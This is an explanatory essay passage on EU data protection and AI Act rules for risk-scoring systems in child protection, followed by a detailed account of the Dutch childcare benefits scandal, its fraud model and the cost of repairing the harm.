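Access rights have limits, because a family's file also contains other people's data. A father could use an access request to find out which teacher reported him, or what his child told a nurse. EU law lets countries restrict access where necessary to protect others, but the restriction has to be proportionate. When a company or agency says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot refuse access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. An agency could therefore withhold the teacher's name and still tell the father that the score counted three earlier reports.

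### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. Article 14 requires the company or agency that develops such a system to build it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A screen that replaces the risk score with "high-risk protocol" and gives no reasons would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

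Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to keep the system's logs and to monitor how it works. The agency must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. New York's child protection agency does not tell families that it uses such a system, but would have to if a comparable rule applied there.

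Under Article 27, a public agency must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who may be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The agency reports the results to a supervisory authority. Green recommends a similar review before adoption, but Article 27 requires the agency only to describe its oversight plan, not to show that the plan works.

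Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a right to an explanation when an agency makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not require the decision to be based "solely" on the output, so a supervisor's approval would not defeat the claim as it might under the GDPR. Article 86 would therefore fill much of the gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR, but only for listed uses.

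The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the Act for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems in use before the later date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An agency that installs a model in 2027 and does not change its design could therefore have until 2030.

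The amendment did not change the starting date of Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives as August 2, 2026, so on paper the right to an explanation already applies. But Article 6, which classifies listed systems as "high-risk", does not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk before then, and that older systems stay outside the Act even longer. A parent could answer that legislators postponed other articles but not Article 86. The agency's argument seems stronger, at least for older systems, because their exemption covers the whole Act.

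### Whether child protection is on the list

Annex III does not mention child protection. A family would have to fit hotline screening under another use, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give some help with that:

| Listed use | Why screening might fit | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services | The category includes social services, and a score may affect which families get help | Parents do not apply for an investigation |
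| Police or similar bodies assessing who may become a crime victim | Child abuse is usually a crime | A child protection agency mostly does administrative work |
| Classifying emergency calls or dispatching first responders | Some callers report a child in immediate danger | Most referrals are not emergencies |

The first row is the most promising. The draft treats software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk even though a person then examines each claim, because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. A hotline score also selects people for scrutiny, but scrutiny of a claim affects a benefit that someone has asked for, while a child protection investigator may never decide about a benefit.

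The European Commission would leave software off the list if it only identifies people in need of preventive care and nobody uses the results to prioritize people or influence their access to that care. A tool that finds families a city might offer counseling could be left off, but not if the city also uses the score to decide who gets a place first.

The second row could protect families unevenly. The European Commission classes a tool that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence, partly from social services records, as high-risk when police use it. That entry would not apply if a child protection agency used nearly the same model for its own administrative work. The family would then have fewer rights, even though the agency's visit might lead to a child's removal.

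AEQUITAS, a research project on fairness in AI, took the narrow view in its *Introduction and background*, writing that its tool for detecting child neglect does not directly affect people in the listed areas. It added that any bad outcomes for parents are likely to be justified, "assuming the system's flagging is accurate and responsibly used." That assumption leaves out the problem the safeguards are meant to address, which is that some flags will be wrong.

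Human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. An agency also could not use the exemption for minor preparatory tasks, because it never applies to systems that profile individuals, and using personal records to predict a child's removal is profiling. The score's status therefore depends on whether its use is listed as high-risk, and the present wording probably does not cover a score used only to send investigators. The Commission could still clarify this in the guidelines.

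### How the Dutch benefits model worked

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known European case in which a model selected families and the officials' checks failed. It concerned benefit payments rather than child protection, but the families had many of the safeguards that agencies now promise, including human reviewers, a right to object and access to a court.

The Dutch state reimburses working parents for part of the cost of registered childcare. The tax authority, which ran the scheme, paid the benefit in advance and settled the exact amount later. The benefit covered most of the childcare costs of parents on low incomes, so they had the most to repay if an official rejected their claim.

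From 2013, the tax authority used a model that scored claims for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that staff received no information about why a claim had a high score. Until 2018, one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a foreign nationality raised the score. The government later acknowledged that a low income could raise it too.

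If the model selects a mother's claim because she has a low income and a foreign passport, a reviewer who knows this can see that neither fact is evidence of fraud. But a reviewer who knows only that the model selected her claim will look for something wrong with it, and a year of childcare invoices often contains some error. The Dutch reviewers started out suspecting fraud, whereas Allegheny's screeners form a view of the danger before they see a score.

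### What the rules and the staff added

The law, not the model, determined the amounts. For years, the tax authority read the rules on childcare benefits as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the cost lost the benefit for the whole year.

Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,800, and the mother could prove that she had paid only €900 of her €1,200 share. Under a proportionate rule, the state would have reclaimed a few hundred euros at most. Under the all-or-nothing reading of the law, she had to repay the full €10,800, or €32,400 if officials found the same gap in each of three years. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019.

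Officials made things worse by stopping payments before finishing their inquiries, asking for documents that parents had already sent, and leaving objections unanswered for months or years. They labeled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often without examining the individual case, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan. Families lost jobs, homes and marriages.

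Some of the worst treatment began with staff rather than the model. In 2014, a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used a childminding agency that the team suspected of fraud. Many of those parents had a second nationality, and most had done nothing wrong.

The model partly determined who suffered, and the rules and officials mostly determined how much. If the software had chosen claims at random, fewer poor and foreign parents would have been reviewed, but a small mistake could still have ruined anyone selected. If the rule had been proportionate and officials had read the letters, a bad flag would have meant some paperwork for the family. It is hard to say how many victims the model selected, because compensation depends on how the tax authority treated people, not on how it came to choose them.

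A hotline model is similar. A false positive does more damage if investigators arrive expecting guilt than if the mistaken visit ends quickly and leaves no lasting record, and testing the model alone would miss most of that difference.

### Six years of warnings and inquiries

Parents, their lawyers and a few officials had warned of the problem long before the government acted. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of the families at the childminding agency and urged the tax authority to compensate them. That same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should pay the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

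Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing for documents. In 2019, a committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" at the tax authority. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed the strict law, and the judges who had upheld the harsh reading of it. The government of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on January 15, 2021. A year later, Rutte formed a new government with the same coalition parties.

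The data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. European privacy law thus led to a finding against the model, but only after the harm had happened, and the fines did not go to the parents.

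Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the same model would today clearly count as a listed high-risk use. Once the duties for such uses apply, parents would be told that software had helped to select them and could ask what part it had played. This might have exposed the model's use of nationality years earlier, but it would not have changed the repayment rule.

### What repair has cost

In December 2020, the government promised €30,000 to each parent whom the tax authority had wronged, regardless of the size of the loss, after a quick check. Parents who had lost more could ask for a full assessment, and then go to a separate committee for further damages. The state also canceled many of their public debts and took over some private ones. A later scheme gave their children between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on age.

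The flat payment let parents receive some money without first proving every loss. But it also drew many applicants for officials to sort. About 70,000 people applied, and the government recognized more than 40,000 as victims. Full assessments fell far behind their legal deadlines, partly because staff had to reconstruct files that were years old. Some parents went to court just to get a decision.

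The government first set aside about €500 million for the repair. By 2022 the estimate had passed €5 billion, and it continued to rise. A proportionate rule would have cost the state a small fraction of that. Palmen, the adviser whose warning went unheeded, became the minister responsible for the repair in late 2024. As of 2025, the repair was scheduled to finish at the end of 2027, seven years after the promise of €30,000.

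Money is also a poor remedy for some of the losses. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who were placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020. That figure does not show that the repayments caused the placements, and a 2022 study by the same office found that affected families were, on average, no more likely to face child protection measures than similar families. Debt may still have broken up individual households. A corrected record and a payment cannot restore the years a child has spent in another home, and a court cannot simply reverse the placement if the child has since settled there.
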